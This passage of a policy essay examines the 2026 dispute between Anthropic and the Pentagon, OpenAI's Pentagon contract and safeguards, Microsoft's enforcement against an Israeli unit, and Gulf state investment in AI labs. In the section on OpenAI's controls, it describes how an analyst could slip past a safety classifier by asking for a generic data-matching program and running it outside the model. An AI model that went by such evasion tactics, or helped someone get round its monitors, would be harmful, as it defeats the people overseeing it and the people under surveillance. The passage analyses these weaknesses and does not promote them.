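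Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events. The two exclusions had been in Anthropic's terms for two years, so they were unlikely to have suddenly become intolerable. No official had raised a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement.

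The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Lin was judging a much broader set of penalties. A contract dispute could explain why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own systems, but not why a housing regulator had to stop using it or why a defence contractor could not use it for civilian work. The majority in Washington was reviewing only the Pentagon's own exclusion, and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

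Neither account of the motive is comforting to a lab with red lines. If Katsas is right, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for keeping its promise and was entitled to do so. If Lin is right, Anthropic might have been safer refusing quietly. But a lab has to state its red lines publicly if it wants outsiders to rely on them or notice when it abandons them.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled on the request by mid-November. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that it had received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit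 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, says the full court will probably take the case and counts three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings for the executive. After Lin's decision, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal that ruling as well.

For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Under Lin's ruling, other agencies can still buy Claude, and contractors can still use it for their other customers.

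### The government's levers

Refusing to buy is the simplest way for a customer to punish a supplier, and nobody in either case disputed the Pentagon's right to do it. Amodei himself wrote that choosing contractors was "the Department's prerogative". The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic but could not stop using Claude immediately, so for months it depended on a supplier it had described as an unacceptable threat.

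The Pentagon can also restrict its contractors' use of a lab's systems. A hypothetical firm might maintain radar software for the Air Force and sell scheduling software to hospitals. Both laws let the Pentagon keep Claude out of covered military work, so the firm might have to rebuild the radar software without it. Under Hegseth's announcement, the firm could not have used Claude for the hospitals either. Read literally, the announcement also covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and supply much of Anthropic's computing power. If they had obeyed it, Anthropic might have been unable to run its models for anyone.

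The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban on commercial dealings, but he never withdrew it, and almost four weeks passed before Lin suspended it. By then, according to the district court's order, law firms were advising contractors to reconsider their links with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company in alarm. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Even without an announced ban, the Pentagon has wide discretion over whom it hires, so it could quietly pass over contractors that use Claude, and a company would find that very hard to prove.

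Hegseth never carried out his threat to compel supply under the Defense Production Act. Compulsion might have worked better than exclusion if the aim was to get Claude without the red lines. Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in the contract, so the Pentagon already had a model that it could technically use for surveillance, but it needed permission. Anthropic would have had to fight a compulsory order in court while the armed forces went on using Claude.

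The president's threat of civil and criminal consequences concerned Anthropic's conduct during the phase-out, and Amodei had already promised a smooth transition. Still, a company that many agencies regulate has to take such a threat seriously. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into Anthropic is weak evidence of retaliation, because it also covers OpenAI, which had signed with the Pentagon. But it shows how much investigators can demand of a company before anyone has proved wrongdoing.

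Export controls play no part in Lin's account of the dispute. They would give the administration some leverage, since it decides how strict they are and Anthropic wants them tightened. But loosening them would be a clumsy way to punish one company, because it would help Chinese competitors against every American lab, including those that had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

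The Pentagon's award was worth at most $25 million a quarter over its two years. Anthropic's third-quarter sales and growth imply revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, of which the contract would have been about 0.2 per cent. Sales were presumably lower when the dispute began, but even if they were only a quarter as high, the contract would have made up less than 1 per cent of them.

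Anthropic told Lin that if the penalties remained fully in force, they would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent. They would also cut its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of the contract.

Anthropic's actual losses are harder to establish. According to Reuters, the company claimed that the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in business by September. Anthropic is suing over those losses, so it has strong reason to estimate them high, and the government responded by citing the company's growth in the spring. Lin gave the growth figures little weight because her injunction had suspended most of the penalties by then. The growth therefore shows that Anthropic can do very well without the Pentagon, but not that it would have survived a ban on dealing with any defence contractor.

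Investors do not seem to have been deterred. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between May and November, while the Pentagon's own exclusion was in force. The prospectus for the November share sale did warn that political backlash could harm the business, and Hoffman and colleagues put "Trump risk" in the headline of their report on the prospectus. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. It might make another refusal slightly easier, because shareholders who bought after reading it would have little ground to complain that they were not told of the risk.

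### How much the refusal proves

Anthropic's supporters can argue that the refusal proved the company was acting on principle, because refusing hurt the company. Amodei knew about both threats when he refused, and mentioned them in his statement. A lab that cared only about money would probably have signed rather than give up a small contract and risk losing billions for whatever goodwill it expected to gain. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to do either of the forbidden things, so Anthropic could have accepted the clause, cited that assurance publicly, and kept its customer.

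Amodei may not have expected the full punishment. He had called the threats contradictory, no American company had ever received the designation, and he could hope a court would stop it. This weakens the evidence somewhat, but he still took a serious risk, and Anthropic did not give way after the threats turned out to be real.

Before the confrontation, Anthropic had given up nearly all its other restrictions on military use when the Pentagon asked. These concessions suggest that a rule in its usage policy may not last long against an important customer, even if a red line does.

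The red lines may have been slightly flexible. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call in real time to ask for an exception to one of them. He was the company's opponent in the case, and he presented the offer as a demand for a role in military decisions. If his account is accurate, Anthropic was willing to consider allowing a use it had ruled out. An emergency exception can be sensible, but outsiders who rely on the red line would want to know about the exception.

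The refusal also left extensive military work in place. Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude for all other uses as long as the Pentagon needed it. American forces reportedly used the model in the war with Iran, and Amodei could not fully explain how. One would expect this under the arrangement Lin describes, in which Anthropic can neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor directly observe what it does with the model. In April, a month after the designation, Anthropic was discussing its new Mythos model with the White House, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The company was also spending heavily on securing critical software, at no charge to national security customers.

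The refusal probably brought Anthropic some goodwill. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit, as did 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers. Support from rivals' staff may also help it recruit. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's later growth came from its reputation and how much from better models.

These objections limit what the refusal proves more than they refute it. In February, any gain in goodwill was uncertain, while the threats were specific and had a deadline. The Pentagon also probably wouldn't have fought so bitterly over two exclusions that meant nothing, although it may have cared mostly about the precedent. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will accept a large loss to keep these two red lines in a dispute with national attention. It is much weaker evidence about surveillance of foreigners, which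 Anthropic never refused, or about demands that an agency makes in secret.

The punishment also affects promises that other labs make. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and the trade associations that wrote to her said their members feared similar treatment. In October one of them, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeal ruling had left contractors more uncertain. Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because the Pentagon provided little of its revenue and investors were eager to fund it. A smaller lab that had made the same promise just as sincerely, but earned half its income from federal agencies, might not survive the months it would take to get a ruling.

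## What contract terms and technical controls can secure

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business because it wanted two written exceptions to "all lawful uses". OpenAI accepted the "all lawful" standard within hours and said its red lines were protected. It can accept that standard and keep its red lines only if the uses they forbid are already unlawful or it has some other way of blocking them, and OpenAI argues that both are true.

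It published a few paragraphs of its agreement on 28 February 2026 and two more clauses on 2 March. The rest is secret, apart from heavily redacted pages that the government released in a lawsuit.

### The clauses OpenAI published

The opening clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that, as written, this gives OpenAI no separate right to forbid a use that the law allows. Anthropic had wanted that right, and suppliers often have it. When an agency buys ordinary commercial software, the seller's standard terms, including any usage policy, are the starting point. But the Pentagon made its 2025 awards to the four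 labs as "other transactions", agreements outside the main federal procurement rules in which each side has only the rights it negotiates.

The clause on weapons forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Because of the word "independently", a model could still pick targets for an officer to approve. It is also unclear when, if ever, the human-control condition would apply. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires only "appropriate" human judgement, which may not mean human control, and Human Rights Watch (2023) complains that it leaves unclear who decides what is appropriate. When the Pentagon issued the current version in January 2023, the official responsible told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

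The contract does repeat the directive's requirement for rigorous testing in realistic conditions before anyone deploys AI in such a weapon. This partly addresses Amodei's worry that the weapons will be unreliable, but it doesn't address the worry that they will obey whatever orders they are given.

OpenAI's red line on high-stakes automated decisions has the same condition. The contract covers only decisions that existing rules already require a human to approve. For example, it wouldn't require an official to approve a citizen's loyalty score unless another rule already did.

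On surveillance, the February text required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other authorities. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seems to permit constrained monitoring. For domestic policing, it deferred to the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in law enforcement.

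Repeating the law in a contract can give an AI lab its own grounds to object when the government breaks that law. OpenAI generally could not sue the Pentagon for violating someone else's constitutional rights. But if the Pentagon had promised OpenAI in a contract to respect those rights, the company could claim breach of contract and perhaps withdraw its model.

### "Intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws"

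Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. ChatGPT uninstalls rose by an estimated 295 per cent in a day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement, and published new contract language on 2 March. The parties had apparently not yet signed it the next morning, according to sources cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

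Under the new contract language, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals. The contract also states that the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with purchased personal data. If this means what it appears to mean, it is an improvement and would protect people better than US law, which may well permit an agency to buy and analyse such data.

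The word "intentionally" could remove much of that protection. Suppose an analyst asks the model to find a foreign agent's contacts among all the phones in the nurse's city. The model profiles thousands of Americans along the way, but the analyst's purpose is to catch a spy. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) objects that compliance may come to depend on how the agency describes the task instead of what the task does to people. The government has used this kind of distinction before. In March 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added "Not wittingly". A few months later, Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA routinely collected such data.

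Even if no agency can promise never to pick up an American's data by accident, as OpenAI could reasonably reply, the contract could have defined "domestic surveillance" to include foreseeable accidental collection, or required the Pentagon to treat it as a regulated event. OpenAI has not said that the unpublished pages do either.

The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" might mean only that the ban agrees with the law, or it might limit the ban to surveillance that the law already forbids. Under the second reading, analysing purchased data is allowed whenever buying it was legal. Tillipman leans towards this narrower protection because the published agreement relies mostly on laws that the government interprets. But that reading would leave the sentence about purchased data with almost no effect, and courts are usually reluctant to read a clause that way. Even so, the sentence records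 only what the Pentagon "understands", so it is less secure than a plain prohibition.

The ban also depends on what counts as surveillance. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would use the word for compiling dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not neutral, but a Pentagon lawyer could make the same argument.

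OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. The published clauses do not contain this exclusion. Carson told The Intercept he did not believe it was in the contract, because it would keep the model out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

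Even a firm exclusion of intelligence agencies would not cover US Special Operations Command, a combatant command that bought location data from a Muslim prayer app. Nolan describes a similar problem with a reported assurance that the contract does not cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs covert intelligence gathering. Military bodies can analyse much the same data under Title 10, which governs the armed forces.

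### Whether the agreement freezes today's law

A contract that refers to Pentagon policy offers weak protection if the Pentagon can change the policy. OpenAI says such changes cannot weaken its agreement, because the agreement refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today".

The published text supports that claim only where it cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023. It does not tie the surveillance laws to a date, and its opening clause refers to "applicable law", which would normally mean the law at the time of use. Astral Codex Ten considers OpenAI's interpretation highly non-standard, as does the national security lawyer consulted for the post. Washington Technology is more cautious, because an unpublished page might adopt the versions of these authorities in effect on a particular date.

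The answer may soon matter because the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy may change. In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on military and intelligence AI, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the Pentagon to update the policy as a result, perhaps radically. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security.

A contract that froze the 2023 directive's terms would keep the requirement for human judgement for OpenAI's models even if the new directive dropped it. But the 2023 directive bans no weapon, so the contract would preserve only a vague standard and some testing rules. Freezing surveillance law would similarly guard against future loopholes but not existing ones. Legislation would protect the human judgement requirement more strongly, because the Pentagon could not repeal it by itself. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel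 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, though this would not make "appropriate" any clearer.

### What OpenAI's own controls could catch

OpenAI lists four safeguards besides the contract's wording: it provides the model only through the cloud, runs its own safety stack, places staff with security clearances alongside the customer, and can terminate the agreement.

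Under a cloud-only arrangement, the Pentagon sends requests over a network and never gets a copy of the model to install on a drone. OpenAI concludes that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because those need a model on board. That is plausible for a weapon that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but as Astral Codex Ten replies, a model in a data centre can steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot can. An agency that wanted to profile a city would use a data centre anyway, so for surveillance the main benefit of the cloud is that every request passes through software that OpenAI controls.

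The safety stack includes classifiers, which are programs that read requests and answers and flag or block those that break a rule. Suppose an analyst uploads the location records of every phone in a city and asks the model to identify the phones' owners. A good classifier could block the request before the model identifies anyone, whereas a contract only gives OpenAI grounds to object afterwards.

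An analyst who expected this could instead ask the model to write a program that matches two tables and test it on invented names. The agency could then run the program on the real records without AI. The request would not mention surveillance. The classifier also could not easily tell whether a phone belonged to an American, or whether the agency had bought the data, intercepted it or obtained a warrant. A monitor that examined many requests together would be harder to fool than one that read each one separately, but OpenAI has published too little about its system for outsiders to judge it.

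A classifier is useful only if OpenAI is allowed to keep it on. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack, but the contract allows all lawful purposes. Washington Technology asks which provision prevails when the stack blocks a lawful request, and the published clauses do not settle this. In a January memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks one can reasonably read this as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms. The agency that manages much of the government's civilian purchasing has proposed a similar rule that would bar AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

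Altman seems to expect friction with officials. He told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to want them "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also assumed that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted. NSPM-11 has since made such friction riskier. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. A company whose classifier kept blocking lawful requests could plausibly meet that description.

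OpenAI's cleared engineers might notice things a classifier would miss, such as a meeting about joining two databases. But they are there mainly to make the product work, and the Pentagon has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. The lawyer Astral Codex Ten consulted was very sceptical that the engineers would be meaningfully involved in sensitive operations. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." An engineer who saw a breach could report it to cleared colleagues but could not lawfully describe classified work to a journalist.

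Terminating a contract can only stop future use. In an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in a dispute must typically keep working and seek money later. Under an "other transaction", the supplier's rights depend on what it negotiated, and OpenAI has not said which kind of agreement it signed. OpenAI might also be unable to leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. OpenAI would also weigh what happened to Anthropic before terminating.

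### Better than a usage policy?

OpenAI claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The company says other labs weakened their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies.

This argument has some force, because Anthropic cannot see or control Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to a court filing reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was broader and clearer than OpenAI's, but it depended on the Pentagon's honesty. A vaguer ban enforced by a working classifier might stop more surveillance.

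Astral Codex Ten partly agrees. It argues that, of OpenAI's safeguards, only technical controls that block some lawful uses might enforce the company's red lines. It therefore finds it strange that OpenAI has not published the provision that lets it operate such controls.

It is also hard to see why the Pentagon would have agreed to one. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the model, which is much closer to the interference officials said they feared from Anthropic. The Pentagon may have accepted the deal because it kept a right to override the classifiers, or because it trusted OpenAI more. An override would leave OpenAI's best safeguard under its customer's control.

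OpenAI could clear this up without revealing any military operation by publishing the terms that govern its safety stack. Mulligan at first promised a fuller explanation of the contract, then told a critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would settle the matter. He thought OpenAI might know its red lines were fake, or might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. Until OpenAI publishes the terms, outsiders have little reason to put much trust in the safety stack.

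### The contract files

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The outlet is also suing OpenAI over copyright, a conflict it discloses in its articles.

Document P00003 expands OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract and defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Another document, which both parties signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 that day. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports how the government's account of the clause changed.

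| Who | Position on the "minimal refusal rates" clause |
|---|---|
| Justice Department lawyer for the Pentagon | The document is the signed and executed contract |
| The same lawyer, hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI | Disregard that; the Pentagon needs more time to investigate |
| Trevor Tiedeman, Pentagon official | It may be a draft; unsure what it is or why the Pentagon released it |
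| The same lawyer, days later | It "was not the final version"; the correct document will follow at an unspecified date |
| Jacob Bliss, Pentagon spokesman | The phrase is in no active Pentagon contract with OpenAI |
| Nate Evans, OpenAI spokesman | The Pentagon proposed the clause; OpenAI rejected it and never agreed to it |

The clause was in a document the Pentagon released, and OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it. The dispute is over whether OpenAI ever accepted it. The February signature and the lawyer's first answer suggest that it did. So does the fact that The Intercept had asked only for final contracts and received no pages marked as drafts. But OpenAI's denial is specific, the Pentagon now supports it, and government offices sometimes release the wrong file. The final version of P00003 would probably resolve the question, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave it to The Intercept.

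The clause would not necessarily have permitted surveillance. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for an airstrike, so an army with lawful targets has an obvious reason to want a model that refuses less. Such a model could still run behind OpenAI's classifiers. But Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". If she is right, the clause is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it is not providing "guardrails off" models.

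The classified deployment agreement of 27 February has a section under the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government blacked out all the text. It also blacked out all the text under "System Oversight", which might describe the controls OpenAI says it has. That heading is modest evidence that the parties agreed on some form of oversight, but it doesn't show who oversees whom.

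The pages on Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on those companies' classified deployments. The omission is therefore not yet good evidence that OpenAI negotiated better terms.

### How Microsoft enforced its terms

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, although it had no classifier monitoring what the unit did. On 6 August the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, had alleged that an Israeli surveillance agency was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank (Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025)). Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling and a technical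 consultancy to investigate (Microsoft 2025).

Smith, Microsoft's president, announced the result to staff on 25 September. His *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* explains that the investigators examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. They did not open the customer's files because the company had promised its customers privacy. Microsoft's records supported parts of the Guardian's story, with evidence about the Israeli ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

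Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information about the surveillance that the company could not access. Microsoft used its own records to check what the Guardian had published.

Microsoft's decision shows that a company will sometimes enforce its terms against a military customer. But the decision took 50 days, and the surveillance may have continued elsewhere. According to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the customer, Unit 8200, seemed to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud.

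### Why classified networks are harder

A similar discovery would be less likely on an American classified network, because an American who exposed classified surveillance would risk prison. A promise is less credible when a breach is harder to detect. People still leak, as Snowden did, and the Guardian's sources evidently knew a lot about a secretive Israeli unit. But a lab cannot rely on a leak, and the surveillance may go on for years before one happens.

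The lab's own records would probably help less, too. A huge archive of recorded calls takes up a conspicuous amount of storage, but an agency that kept purchased records on its own servers and sent a language model a few thousand questions about them might look like any other busy customer. OpenAI would have to read the requests to tell the difference. It says its system allows this, but Anthropic says it could not do so. Any investigators OpenAI hired would need security clearances.

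Microsoft was also dealing with a foreign ministry, which could switch suppliers but could not bar Microsoft from American defence work. OpenAI would be accusing its own government, and it could not publish classified evidence. If it withdrew its model, its staff and users might learn only that a contract had ended, and they would probably learn nothing if it ignored the breach.

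## What state investors gain from a stake

Anthropic ruled out Saudi money in 2024 and took Qatari money in September 2025. Amodei explained the change to staff in a July 2025 Slack message that WIRED obtained. He thought the company could accept Gulf capital without giving Gulf governments much power over it, as long as it refused anything else they asked for.

### Amodei's memo

Amodei put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and wrote that without that money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He admitted that taking it would enrich "dictators", which he called "a real downside". But he thought a rule that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success would be "a pretty difficult principle to run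 a business on".

He also conceded that investors would gain "some soft power". Refusing a request from a fund that might invest again is awkward, even if the fund has never made a threat. The American Bazaar reports that his remedy was to seek "purely financial" investment, find out how much Anthropic could raise without granting anything else, and refuse if the investors asked for more.

Amodei mainly wanted to withhold data centres from Gulf states. Anthropic had opposed building large training clusters in the region because a government with the chips on its soil could use them for military advantage or as leverage over democracies. A state that only buys shares receives profits but no chips. According to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*, Amodei had wanted Washington to stop every American lab from building there, and feared a "race to the bottom" if it did not. Once other labs went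 ahead, he argued, Anthropic was at a disadvantage and could reasonably offset some of it by taking money.

He expected critics to call this hypocrisy and dismissed the problem as a "Comms Headache". He saw no inconsistency in a company arguing that nobody should be allowed to do something, then reluctantly doing it too if the argument fails and everyone else does it.

Amodei drew a good distinction between money and chips, and he was franker about the drawbacks than companies usually are in public. But "hold firm" is only an intention, and he stated it privately. If the message had not leaked, no outsider could have noticed if Anthropic yielded.

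Anthropic lost no funding through its earlier refusal of Saudi money, which CNBC reported in March 2024. The shares for sale belonged to the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the proceeds went to FTX's estate. A company belonging to Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, bought about $500 million of those shares, so Emirati state money was invested in Anthropic more than a year before the memo. By July 2025 Anthropic wanted the capital for itself, so refusing it would have meant giving up funding.

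People who object to Gulf money tend to conflate three complaints. They may mean that the investors can influence Anthropic's decisions, that Anthropic is complicit because it enriches a repressive state or lends it respectability, or that it is inconsistent to condemn one autocracy and take money from another. Each complaint needs its own evidence. A stake too small to influence anything could still make a ruler billions of dollars, and a company that had never criticised any government could be complicit without being inconsistent.

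### How much of Anthropic Abu Dhabi owns

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) invested in Anthropic before MGX did. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) describes Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had previously ignored. According to Zawya, QIA also took part in the next two rounds.

| Date | Amount raised | Anthropic's valuation | Gulf state investors |
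|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | QIA |
| February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | QIA; MGX as a co-lead |
| May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | QIA; MGX |
| November 2026 (public offering) | $81bn | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price | MGX |

Two days before Anthropic announced the February round, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. At $300 million, MGX would have provided 1 per cent of the round and bought 0.08 per cent of the company. At $900 million, it would have bought only 0.24 per cent.

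MGX must own much more than that now. Its paper gain of about $20 billion is based on the first day's closing price of $97.17, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. That is 4.6 times the February valuation, so $300 million invested then would be worth at most $1.4 billion. To gain $20 billion on shares bought only in February, MGX would have needed to invest about $5.6 billion and would now own about 1.5 per cent of Anthropic. If it had bought all its shares in May, it would have needed to invest about $25 billion and would now own 2.5 per cent, but that seems implausible because other investors led the May round.

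These sums ignore dilution, which shrinks each holding as a company issues new shares, so the true outlays would be somewhat higher. But Varghese reports that MGX already had a stake before February, and cheap early shares could explain much of the gain. A fair guess is that MGX owns between 1 and 2 per cent. An American prospectus must name anyone who holds more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares, and MGX is probably well below that.

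MGX is one of Anthropic's largest institutional shareholders, excluding founders and strategic partners, according to the Chinese business news outlet 界面 (*Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元*, 2026). The strategic partners hold far larger stakes. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reads the final prospectus as giving Amazon 14.6 per cent and Google 13.4 per cent.

Abu Dhabi has invested across the AI industry. It conceived MGX in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a global scramble for AI, and the firm aims to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, which was its fifth follow-on investment in that company. Other Gulf investors concentrated on xAI. Fortune (2026) names QIA, the Oman Investment Authority and Saudi prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding as foundational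 investors in xAI's December 2024 round. MGX will profit if any of the three labs does well, so it can risk falling out with one of them.

### Votes, information and the next round

The complaint about influence holds only if a Gulf investor wants something that Anthropic's principles forbid and can penalize Anthropic for refusing. It is easy to imagine an Emirati security agency wanting help finding members of a banned political party, or wanting Anthropic to ignore that the agency was already using Claude to find them.

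A state investor would gain little influence over Anthropic through its votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), ordinary shares carry one vote each, but a special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the general vote. If MGX held 2 per cent of the company, all in voting shares, it would cast about 1.5 per cent of the general vote, which elects only three of the seven directors. No Gulf fund is known to have a seat on the board.

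Shareholders in private companies often receive information that the public does not. According to Varghese, MGX's directors noted strong revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI at a meeting in October. The board's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so whatever MGX learns about three competing American labs can reach him directly. Sales figures wouldn't help him track a dissident, though, and investors do not normally see customers' conversations or the model. Since Anthropic's shares began trading, securities law has also limited what the company can tell one shareholder in private.

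The remaining source of influence is the company's hope of more money, which Amodei himself worried about. Money already invested gives a shareholder little hold over a company, because the company does not have to return it. A customer can stop paying, whereas a shareholder can get its money out only by selling to someone else, and a large, hurried sale would lower the price of its shares. The shareholder can, however, threaten to stay out of the next funding round.

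That threat could be expensive even if the fund would have supplied only a small part of the money. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic is raising $65 billion and the absence of the Gulf funds lowers the share price by 1 per cent. Anthropic must then issue about 1 per cent more shares to raise the same sum, which costs its existing shareholders roughly $650 million, more than three times the maximum value of Anthropic's Pentagon award. But if enough other investors want the shares, the price does not fall and the shareholders lose nothing. According to a Bloomberg story that Gulf News, Varghese's paper, carried in November, orders for Anthropic's public offering were nearly seven times the shares on sale.

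An investor might also benefit without asking for anything, if a company that hopes for more money avoids criticising it. The Intercept points out that Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 focuses on China and leaves out the Emirates. This is weak evidence of influence, because Anthropic would have reason to focus on China anyway, since the main competing labs are there. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic quietly stopped objecting to training clusters in the Gulf.

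Anthropic's suppliers are in a stronger position. Google bought about $10 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the public offering and has agreed to provide up to another $10 billion, subject to conditions. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts also govern when Anthropic can draw such financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. These rights matter more than Google's shares, which carry no vote on general matters. But their existence does not show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

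MGX could acquire that kind of leverage. It and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers and committed a further $5 billion to expand the business. MGX has also invested in SpaceX, which leases computing capacity to Anthropic. Its small stake in SpaceX doesn't appear to give it control over the lease. But if a lab rented capacity directly from an MGX company, MGX would be both its shareholder and its supplier.

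### OpenAI's data centre in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI has crossed the line that Amodei drew between taking Gulf capital and building in the Gulf. In May 2025 it announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. G42 was to build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle were to run it. The same official, Sheikh Tahnoon, chairs both G42 and MGX, one of OpenAI's larger investors.

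Suppose OpenAI refused to help an Emirati ministry find members of a banned party. Officials could delay permits or electricity for the next part of the site without having to give the real reason. The delay is the penalty C in the condition for keeping a promise, and it could be large if OpenAI had already sold the capacity to customers. If Anthropic refused the same ministry, the Emirates could have MGX sell its shares or stay out of the next funding round.

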